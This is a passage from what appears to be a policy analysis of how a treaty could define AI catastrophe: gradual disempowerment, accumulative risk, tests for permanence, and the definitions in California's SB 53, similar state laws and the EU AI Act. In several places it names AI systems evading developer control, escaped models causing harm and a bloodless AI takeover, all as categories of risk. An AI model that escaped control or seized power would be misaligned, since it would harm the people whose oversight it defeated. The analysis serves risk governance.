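Kulveit and colleagues explain how humanity could lose control without a coup, a rebellion or a sudden advance in AI. They give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people entirely. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that it goes unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society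 that didn't depend on people.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, wages will fall, and consumers will lose influence over what companies produce. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. If AI systems also staff the police and the army, the government will no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture would lose a safeguard too, because ideas that ruin their believers have tended to die out with them, and AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation.

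Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Citizens keep their standard of living, but they now rely for it on a government that no longer needs them. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying against restrictions, and countries that hold back on AI may fall behind others. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

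This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and people might resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, and these conflicts could slow or reverse the decline. The objection is strongest for the early stages, when governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Later, according to Kulveit and colleagues, AI surveillance could let a state suppress unrest before it spreads. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they still have leverage. Nobody knows whether they will, which is a reason to include slow disempowerment in a risk budget.

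*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow route to existential catastrophe. It contrasts decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or irreversible decline, with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In the paper's scenario, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecurity have left institutions fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

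Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse might become global, but it does not explain why the collapse would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Her argument is therefore more convincing for global catastrophe than for existential catastrophe.

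### What a limit on an event would miss

A treaty that limits the probability of an "event" suits decisive risk. Accumulative risk also ends in an identifiable collapse, but the cause is hard to assign. The trigger might be small, and it might be unrelated to AI. If a solar storm brought down power grids weakened by decades of damage from AI, a panel could blame the storm. The collapse would not have happened without that damage either, but it probably would have happened without any single model, and each developer could truthfully say so about its own products.

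The process Kulveit and colleagues describe might have no trigger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no "single defining event". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Convergence Analysis, warns that there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

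Slow change can also fall below Greaves's 50% threshold. If ten successive changes each destroy 20% of the remaining expected value, only about 11% is left (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), but no single change comes near the threshold.

One remedy is to compare the world at two dates. Greaves considers a definition on which an existential catastrophe happens between two times if expected value, calculated from objective chances, falls by a large fraction. She slightly prefers her own version, because it is unclear which scientific description of the world should supply the chances. But the comparison has a clear advantage for slow change, because it doesn't require a single event. Ord takes a similar approach to delayed disasters such as climate change, counting them in the century in which they pass the point of no return. A risk budget could similarly limit the probability that the world reaches a certain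 state by a certain date.

Measuring how close the world is to that state would be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that researchers lack outside reference points and do not know where the tipping points lie. Labour's share of income could fall almost to zero while voters kept firm control of the law and the army, so the indicators are useful for estimating the risk but not for defining the event.

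### Substitutes for permanence

No authority could certify permanent disempowerment when it happened. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Suppose a panel starts with a 50% probability that a regime can never fall and a 50% probability that it has a 2% chance of falling each year. If the regime survives for 25 years, the panel should raise its probability of permanence to only 62%. Even after a century, the figure would be 88%.

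The panel might not be free to say so, since a dictatorship could keep it in place and tell it what to conclude. A limit on probability can work without a later ruling, because experts make their estimates beforehand. They still need to have the same event in mind, and it helps if they can eventually check some of their forecasts. The table compares four tests that could be used in place of permanence.

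| Test | What it lets in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of power has lasted 25 years | A tyranny that falls in its thirtieth year | A permanent takeover that happens less than 25 years before the budget period ends |
| Experts see no realistic means of reversal within 50 years | A regime that would fall after 60 years | A secret lock-in that appears reversible |
| Experts put the chance of ever recovering below 5% | A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, even if people do overthrow it | A permanent takeover that seemed to have a 10% chance of reversal |
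| People have lost specific powers, such as command of the armed forces and the ability to shut down AI systems | A brief loss that people soon repair | A population that keeps these powers but that AI systems persuade never to use them |

The first test is the easiest to apply, but its result would come far too late to help anyone. Lengthening the period, even to a million years, would bring it closer to true permanence but make it useless for checking forecasts. The third requires experts to judge the whole of the future, for which they have the least evidence. The fourth relies on facts that inspectors could verify, so it would work better as a warning sign than as the definition of the catastrophe.

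That leaves the second, which covers a period short enough for experts to reason about from existing weapons, institutions and technology. A treaty might define the event this way: *by 2100, AI has brought the world to a state in which people outside a small ruling group have no realistic way, within the following fifty years, to change who or what directs it.* This covers a seizure of power by machines, a permanent human dictatorship and a comfortable population that cannot change course. It excludes advisers whom people can still dismiss, and it does not require a single event or culprit. It also covers a secret lock-in, because it depends on the facts rather than on what experts believe, although a panel might fail to detect one.

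This definition would count some tyrannies that last sixty years and then fall, which Bostrom would presumably call endurable. Including them is acceptable because many people would live their whole adult lives under such a regime, and a limit on the risk of the wider event also limits the risk of the permanent cases. The drafters would still need to specify what probability of overthrow counts as "realistic". Otherwise one panel could treat a 1% chance as a way out, and another could dismiss it.

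## Mass-casualty events and misuse

Three American states have defined AI catastrophe on a much smaller scale than the loss of humanity's future. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, under which an incident that seriously injures 51 people can count as a catastrophe. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition. Borrowing it could save treaty drafters years of argument over wording, but California wrote it to decide when companies have to disclose risks, which is not the purpose of a global limit.

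### The elements of California's definition

SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

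- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The act's phrase "foreseeable and material" does not specify how probable the harm has to be, so one company could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as material while another ignored it. A risk budget would replace the phrase with a number.

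"Materially contribute" is a looser causal test than the but-for test. If a model saves experienced weapon-makers six months of work, a court could find that it contributed materially even though they might have killed the same people without it. The act also covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model stolen from a company's servers before release could count.

The act adds deaths and serious injuries together but does not define a serious injury. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss. Without that exception, a large drop in share prices after a minor AI incident could legally count as a catastrophe.

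The list of conduct excludes more events than the casualty figure does. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and kills 200 people. The attack does not fit the second item, because the gang supervised the model, or the third, because the model obeyed its users. Or suppose hospitals rely on a model that miscalculates drug doses, and 300 patients die. Nobody built a weapon or lost control of the model, and a dosing error is not obviously one of the listed crimes.

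### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model would have given it too. But if someone posts the answer on an ordinary website, the website arguably counts as such a source, so the exclusion could cover more information as more answers are posted.

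Much also depends on what "substantially similar" means. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the July draft, contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the user through making one. On that view, a set of instructions is not substantially similar to twenty scattered papers, even if the papers contain all the same facts.

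Another exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government. If the US military lawfully used AI weapons and killed thousands of people, the deaths would not count. This makes sense in a state law because California has little power over the armed forces. In a treaty, however, every government would ask for the same exception, and the limit would then omit AI-assisted warfare by states, which is one of the more plausible ways for AI to kill very many people.

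The act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### How the number became 50

California's first attempt, SB 1047, did not specify a number of casualties. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, defined "critical harm" to include "mass casualties," damage of at least $500 million, and other harms of comparable severity. According to the July analysis, it would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

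The table shows the thresholds in SB 1047 and the texts that followed. SB 1047 did not give a number of casualties. In the later texts, the casualty figures combine deaths and serious injuries.

| Text | Date | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| SB 53, draft | July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53, enacted | September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
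| New York's RAISE Act, original | December 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, amended | March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

Lawmakers have given very little reason for these figures. The July analysis says that a high threshold captures "only the most dire situations", which justifies a high number but not 100 in particular. By September the number had fallen to 50. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) drops the remark about dire situations and does not explain the new figure. It lists many amendments that narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, but halving the casualty threshold broadened it.

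New York changed its figure mainly to match California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and that most of the amendments align it with SB 53. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's list of conduct and its exclusions almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

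CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws, finds that all the current American bills use thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion. Several of the texts were copied from one another, so their agreement is poor evidence that 50 is the right number. The best argument for keeping that number is that a company operating in three states can assess its models once instead of three times.

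The lower figure is also misleading because SB 53's definition became narrower in other ways. The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and included models that merely assist in a cyberattack. The enacted law requires a single incident and covers a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervises it or the model has escaped control. The hospital attack that killed 200 people would have met the July definition but does not meet the final one, even though the threshold fell from 100 to 50.

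### The same threshold with different consequences

In California, crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a model and report certain safety incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish or report, mislead the public or break their own framework, but not simply because the risk is too high. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will check compliance rather than enforce a limit on risk.

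A low threshold is reasonable for this purpose, because a company that has to assess a risk that turns out to be minor only spends some staff time and writes a few extra pages. The same threshold would be much more demanding in a law that banned models. New York's original act came closer to such a ban by prohibiting the deployment of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley notes that the amended act dropped the prohibition.

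A casualty threshold can also protect companies from liability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Lowering the threshold in a bill like this would shield companies from more lawsuits, whereas lowering it in SB 53 gives them more duties.

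The draft federal bill uses the threshold to limit when the government can block a model. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent testing and let the government block dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

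The word "imminent" could matter more than any of the numbers. If a model teaches novices to make a pathogen, but they would need two years to do it, the danger might be very large without being imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies" but then said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

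### Company definitions

AI companies have used much higher figures in their own policies. Anthropic's early policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm with similar figures. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, these figures are at least 40 times California's threshold for casualties and at least 200 times its threshold for damage.

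An incident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but would fall below the companies' thresholds. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks as it defines them, so they cannot rely on the higher thresholds to comply. The causal tests also differ. Anthropic's early policy in effect applied the but-for test, whereas the act requires only a material contribution.

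The companies' definitions are closer to what most people would call a catastrophe, but they do not set risk budgets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review of twelve company frameworks, found that companies generally do not define quantitative risk tolerances. Their policies may specify how many deaths would count as severe, but not what probability of those deaths would be acceptable.

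### Misuse is a cause, mass casualties are an outcome

Misuse is a cause of harm, while mass casualties are an outcome. People often discuss them together because an attacker with a biological weapon is the standard example of both. But misuse can lead to anything from a stolen password to human extinction, and mass casualties can also result from an accident or an AI system that escapes control. The July analysis of SB 53 adopts a similar division from the International AI Safety Report, which separates malicious use from malfunctions and from the systemic risks of widespread reliance on AI.

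A budget for "misuse" would have no severity threshold. Criminals already use AI for fraud, so some misuse in the next year is practically certain, and a limit on its probability would be meaningless. A budget for "mass casualties from misuse" would have a threshold, but it would exclude the same harm from other causes.

Suppose terrorists use an AI model to design a pathogen and deliberately release it, killing five million people. Now suppose a university researching vaccines uses the same model to design the same pathogen, which escapes through a faulty air filter and kills just as many. A limit on misuse would cover only the terrorists' release, and SB 53 might do the same, since a research sample is not obviously a biological "weapon". If investigators could not tell whether an outbreak was deliberate, nobody would know whether the limit covered it.

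Drafters should define the outcome first and include every cause unless they have a good reason to exclude one. They still need to estimate the risk from each cause separately, because different measures reduce different risks. A company can make misuse harder by refusing dangerous requests and checking who its users are, but those measures do little against a model that escapes from the company's servers. Drafters can then combine these estimates under one limit on the outcome.

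### Hard cases for the California definition

Under SB 53, a chemical leak that an escaped model causes and that seriously injures 51 people is in the same category as a pandemic from an AI-designed weapon that kills five million. This does little harm in a disclosure law, since a company can describe the two risks separately. But a limit on the probability of at least one catastrophe would count the two events equally, which would distort priorities.

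Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophe under this definition is 20%: 19% for incidents with about 60 casualties and 1% for the pandemic. Assume for simplicity that the two never happen in the same year. Governments could lower the total to 19% by eliminating the risk of the pandemic or by reducing the probability of the smaller incidents to 18%. Both would count equally toward the budget, but the first would prevent an average of 50,000 deaths a year (1% of five million) and the second an average of 0.6 casualties (1% of 60). If the second were even slightly cheaper, a government that cared only about meeting the limit would choose it.

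The requirement of a single incident is a problem when one cause produces many small harms. A model acting without supervision might defraud a million people of $2,000 each. The total loss would be $2 billion, and theft by false pretence is on California's list, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes near $1 billion. Similarly, an attacker might make a nerve agent with a model's help and kill ten people in each of six cities over six months. The 60 deaths would meet the act's threshold only if a court treated the attacks as one incident.

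The July wording, with its "scheme, or course of conduct", would have let a court add up the harm in both cases, although 60 deaths would still have been below its threshold of 100. That wording would be a better starting point for a treaty, but it still assumes that somebody is pursuing a plan, and there is no plan when identical copies of a model make the same mistake in a thousand clinics. A treaty could instead add together all the harm that results from the same plan, release or technical fault within a year. The drafters would have to define "fault" narrowly, because if it included something as general as excessive trust in AI, almost every AI-related death in the world would count as part of one event.

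SB 53 counts an attack that destroys $2 billion worth of data and hurts nobody if an unsupervised model carries it out, but not if people direct it. If the model's attack instead closes several ports for a month, whether it counts depends partly on whether lost sales and wages are a "loss of property", which the act does not settle. The act's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties also imply a value of $20 million per casualty, which nobody in the committee's analyses defends.

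Inflation also makes a fixed dollar threshold easier to reach over time. At 3% a year, $1 billion in 25 years will be worth about $480 million in today's money. California requires annual recommendations on whether to update its definitions of frontier models and developers, but not its definition of catastrophic risk. A global limit would be simpler if it counted deaths and left economic damage to a separate limit, if any.

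The last case is a weapon that the attacker could have built without AI. A trained virologist asks a model to check a procedure for making a pathogen, the model finds a mistake, and the resulting outbreak kills thousands. The virologist might have found the mistake alone a month later. SB 53 could well count the outbreak, because the model gave expert-level help and arguably made a material contribution. Anthropic's early policy would not have counted it, because it would have been possible without the model.

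In both committee analyses, legislative staff cite an expert working group's advice that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds. They also describe an MIT classroom exercise in which, within an hour, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and find detailed methods for making them. The exercise suggests that AI can help beginners find dangerous information quickly. But the students did not make a pathogen, so the exercise does not show how much closer they came to having a weapon.

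For a global limit, marginal risk is the right thing to estimate in advance but a poor basis for rulings afterwards. If the probability of a major biological attack is 1% a year without AI and 1.5% with it, AI adds half a percentage point, and a budget should count that amount. If an attack then happens, the chance that AI made the difference is only one in three (0.5 divided by 1.5), assuming that AI never prevents an attack. A panel that had to be confident that the attack would not have happened without AI would reject most such cases, including many in which AI did make the difference. It could more easily rule on whether AI contributed materially, because investigators may be able to recover the attacker's conversations with the model. The treaty would then need to distinguish attacks that AI added from all attacks that AI assisted, or governments would compare a forecast of the former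 with a count of the latter.

### Could the threshold serve as a global limit?

California's definition has a large advantage over extinction and permanent disempowerment because courts can examine the evidence after an incident. If such incidents happen from time to time, researchers can also compare their forecasts with the results.

A suitable ceiling is hard to find. AI is a general-purpose technology used worldwide, and incidents with 51 serious injuries could eventually happen in most years. Governments could then meet a ceiling of 0.1% a year only by giving up much of the technology. They might settle on something achievable, such as 50%. Because a broad event includes the more severe ones, that ceiling would also cap the probability of a pandemic that killed millions, but a cap of 50% a year would give no protection against one.

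A limit on frequency would suit events that recur, but it would not account for differences in severity. If the parties allowed two incidents a year, two pandemics would fall within the limit, as would two chemical leaks.

Parts of the definition are also too narrow for this purpose. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although the legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The act's whistleblower provisions use the same casualty figure but cover foundation models of any size. The definition also excludes a bloodless takeover by AI systems, unless it destroyed enough property. Even a very strict limit on events that meet the definition would therefore not limit the risk of permanent disempowerment this way.

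A threshold for company duties therefore cannot simply be reused as the global definition of catastrophe. A mass-casualty limit could still be useful alongside limits on worse events, with wording closer to this: *within any twelve months, AI systems of any size contribute materially to the deaths of at least 1,000 people through the same plan, release or technical fault.* This covers the vaccine laboratory with a faulty filter, copies of a model that make the same fatal mistake in a thousand clinics, and a human-directed cyberattack on hospitals that kills at least 1,000 patients. It excludes the attack that killed 200 people and the leak that injured 51, which would remain matters for national law. A threshold of 1,000 is as arbitrary as 50, but it is high enough that governments could plausibly agree to keep such events rare.

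## Global catastrophe short of extinction

A disaster that kills 1,000 people and one that kills half of humanity would both count towards a mass-casualty limit, but neither would count towards an extinction limit. To limit the larger disaster more strictly, drafters need a category in between, usually called global catastrophe. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) has urged companies, officials and journalists to distinguish clearly between catastrophic and existential risks. The category's upper bound is fairly easy to set because extinction leaves nobody alive, but the lower bound is harder, and existing definitions put it in very different places.

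### Definitions that count deaths

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, loosely describe a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They count a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, even if some region escapes, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. That vagueness is reasonable in a book's introduction, but a treaty panel would have to decide whether an engineered disease that killed 500,000 people was a catastrophe.

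Other writers soon treated the upper point as a cut-off. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, reported its definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage "or more". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) write in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the US government, that a later paper submitted to the United Nations' disaster agency used "over 10 million fatalities". But Bostrom and Cirkovic chose 10 million deaths as an example of a disaster that was clearly large enough, so the figure is weak evidence of where the boundary should be. Reading 10 million deaths and $10 trillion as equivalent also equates a death with $1 million of damage, whereas California's thresholds imply $20 million per casualty.

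Forecasters often use a much higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. That would be more than 800 million people today. No disaster in modern history comes close. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive. By contrast, Bostrom and Cirkovic list more than ten disasters that each killed over 10 million, including the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and the famine during China's Great Leap Forward. That famine happened in a single country, so they evidently accept that a high death toll can make up for a lack of geographical spread.

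The five-year period also affects what counts. A famine that killed 800 million people evenly over ten years would not count, because only half of them would die in any five-year period. A definition with no period can include too much. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both already exceed the lower threshold. They infer that people who use this threshold have sudden, new events in mind, but they themselves want to include gradual harm as well. A treaty could do this by counting only the deaths that AI adds, through one event or a connected series of events, within a stated number of years.

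### Definitions that describe the damage

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, sets no numerical threshold for a global catastrophe. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. A permanent world dictatorship, which Bostrom and Ord would call an existential catastrophe, could therefore be at most a global catastrophe under the act.

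This vagueness matters little in a law about planning. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on these risks every ten years, and the U.S. Code also calls for proposals on how to assess them better. Nobody breaks the law if the risk is too high, and a planner loses little by including a doubtful case. However, a panel ruling on whether the world had suffered a catastrophe would need to know how much harm is "significant".

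Willis and colleagues made the first assessment under the act. They consider four kinds of consequence:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude
- damage to ecosystems
- instability in economies and governments
- reduced human capability, which includes the loss of health, social ties and control over one's surroundings.

They describe the last three by intensity, geographical extent and duration, which ranges from months to centuries. They reject a definition based on deaths alone because a disaster could kill few people and still bring civil society "to a grinding halt".

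The four categories are a good checklist for governments, but they do not define an event whose probability a treaty could limit. Willis and colleagues give no rule for combining them into a yes-or-no test. They also decline to make probabilities central to the assessment, because they think the evidence for several of the risks, including AI, is too limited. A treaty would have to add both the rule and the probability.

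### Why recovery should stay out of the definition

Many writers separate global from existential catastrophes by asking whether humanity could recover. Willis and colleagues conclude that it is generally difficult to know in advance which kind a given disaster would be. They have high confidence that people can recover from lesser disasters and cannot recover from extinction. They have medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, for which history offers some examples. Their confidence is low for a collapse of civilisation, in which social and political order breaks down quickly and usually with mass death.

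A treaty that counted only disasters from which humanity could recover would also be absurd, because it would cover a plague that killed a fifth of humanity but not one that killed everyone. The definition should therefore set a minimum amount of harm and no maximum. The prospect of recovery can still influence how strict the limit is, because people can learn from a disaster they survive.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

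European law covers a much wider range of harm. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on those models. The impact can come from the models' wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists examples including major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

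The European definition can cover serious harms that a count of deaths would miss. Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to choose staff, and it rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group. Millions of people may lose the chance of a decent job.

It is hard to set a numerical limit on such harms. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and a risk budget needs both. But the definition of systemic risk has no scale of severity, and there is no unit for measuring damage to society as a whole. Limiting the probability of some of the examples would also be meaningless, as with misuse in general, because people already use AI to spread false content every day.

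Another part of the definition would be dangerous in a treaty. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, a model able to help terrorists design a pathogen would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities once competitors released better models, even though it was still as dangerous.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's list of conduct overlaps with much of the first three. The inclusion of manipulation reflects the broader European concern, because a model could change how millions of people vote without injuring anyone.

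The four risks identify sources of harm for companies to examine, but do not specify amounts of harm. Measuring these risks is also an unsolved problem. The code calls for companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. Their own study of AI risk modelling focuses mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and some forms of loss of control, and leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias.

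### Should harm to society count?

Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it should. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities, but they widened its scope after a workshop and further feedback.

Company safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic events that advanced capabilities might cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Raman and colleagues think this focus draws attention away from the hazards of current models and lets the industry avoid responsibility for long-term effects such as mass discrimination and the decline of democratic norms. They expect the most likely insidious harms to come from the cumulative effect of many AI systems in important areas of life. Testing a single model for a single dangerous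 ability would not reveal those harms. They therefore include large-scale societal harm alongside single events, and their definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

One objection to a limit that covers many kinds of harm is that a ceiling high enough to allow for common societal harms would also allow large increases in the risk of rarer catastrophes. A ceiling that allows for frequent small incidents has the same weakness. If serious societal harm from AI had a probability of 30% a year, a ceiling of 35% on the combined risk would let the independent risk of an AI-caused pandemic rise from 0.5% to 5%.

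Governments would also disagree about which changes in values are unwelcome. If AI companions made young people in a conservative country less religious, its government might call this a catastrophe, while other governments saw nothing wrong. Even where governments agreed that a change was harmful, as they might about unemployment, they would have to weigh the harm against benefits such as cheaper goods and medical care, a difficulty they would not have with a pandemic.

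This reply refutes the case for a single limit on every kind of harm, but not the whole Berkeley argument. Raman and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for different categories of risk, so discrimination would not need the same limit as biological weapons. They are also right that cumulative harm can be as bad as a sudden disaster. If AI systems in hospitals, food distribution and power grids became unreliable over several years, and 20 million people died as a result, a treaty should count those deaths even though no single event caused them. Drafters can accept this and still require a minimum number of deaths. They can leave discrimination and false content to ordinary law, which can punish individual offenders and compensate victims.

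### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four disasters, assuming that AI caused each of them.

| Case | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage | A tenth of humanity dead within five years | US act | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 3% of humanity | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Counts if an advanced general-purpose model was responsible |
| The world economy collapses for a decade, with few direct deaths | Counts | Does not count | Probably counts | Counts if an advanced general-purpose model was responsible |
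| A regional nuclear war kills 20 million people | Counts | Counts only if a much larger famine follows | Probably counts | Does not count if the AI was purely military, because the AI Act exempts it |
| Democratic government collapses in many countries | Does not count, unless the economic damage is large enough | Does not count | Arguable | Counts if an advanced general-purpose model was responsible |

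A pandemic that killed about 250 million people across the world would clearly be global. Humanity would probably recover, as it did from the Second World War, which killed a similar share of the population. A treaty's main definition of global catastrophe should still include such a pandemic, because it would be the deadliest disaster in history. A threshold of a tenth of humanity would exclude it and is therefore too high.

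AI could be responsible for part of a pandemic's death toll even if it had nothing to do with the pathogen. If a natural pandemic would have killed 2% of humanity, and AI-generated lies about the vaccine raised this to 3%, AI would have added about 80 million deaths. AI could also save lives, and Willis and colleagues recommend weighing its risks against its benefits. Governments should weigh both when they decide how strict a limit to adopt, but when they check compliance, they should not subtract the lives AI saves from the deaths it causes. Otherwise a company whose model helped to cure malaria could claim the right to release a more dangerous model.

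An economic collapse could also spread worldwide. Willis and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty software. They suggest that AI failures in finance could cause large losses before people had time to intervene. But a $10 trillion loss would be about 23,000 times larger than Knight's, and one firm's failure is little evidence for a decade of depression. AI might start a crash that debt and bad government policy then prolonged. Recovery would be likely once those policies changed.

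The $10 trillion threshold is easier to reach than it looks. World output exceeds $100 trillion a year, so losing 1% a year for ten years would reach it, and few people would call that a catastrophe. A count of deaths may still capture a severe depression. If poverty caused one extra death a year for every 4,000 people, about 10 million more people would die in five years. Researchers could estimate that total from mortality statistics but could not identify the individual victims.

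In a scenario from Willis and colleagues, a nuclear war might begin when a leader orders retaliation after a false warning from an AI system that enemy missiles are on their way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* reports that AI is entering military decision-making and affecting nuclear stability, which makes this a practical concern for militaries. The explosions would be regional, but soot from the fires could cool the climate and ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. Whether the war counted as a global catastrophe would depend on how many people starved there. The world would probably recover, although the countries that fought might not.

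A human would have given the order, but the AI system could still be a cause of the catastrophe, because the leader might not have given the order without the false warning. Obtaining evidence would be a harder problem, because the system's records would be secret and might have burned with the command centre. A panel could not rule on such a case unless governments had agreed in advance to preserve records abroad and disclose them after a war.

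In the last case, politicians in thirty countries use AI-generated propaganda to win elections and then stop holding them. The effect would be wide enough to call global, but countries can regain democracy, as Germany, Spain and Chile did. Proving that AI was responsible would be very difficult. Willis and colleagues cite research showing that people have used AI to help manipulate political opinion, but a panel would have to show that the elections would have gone differently without it. Autocratic governments would also refuse to sign a treaty that classed their form of government as a catastrophe. The case is therefore a poor fit for this category. If the new regimes became impossible to remove and came to dominate the world, a limit on permanent disempowerment would cover them.

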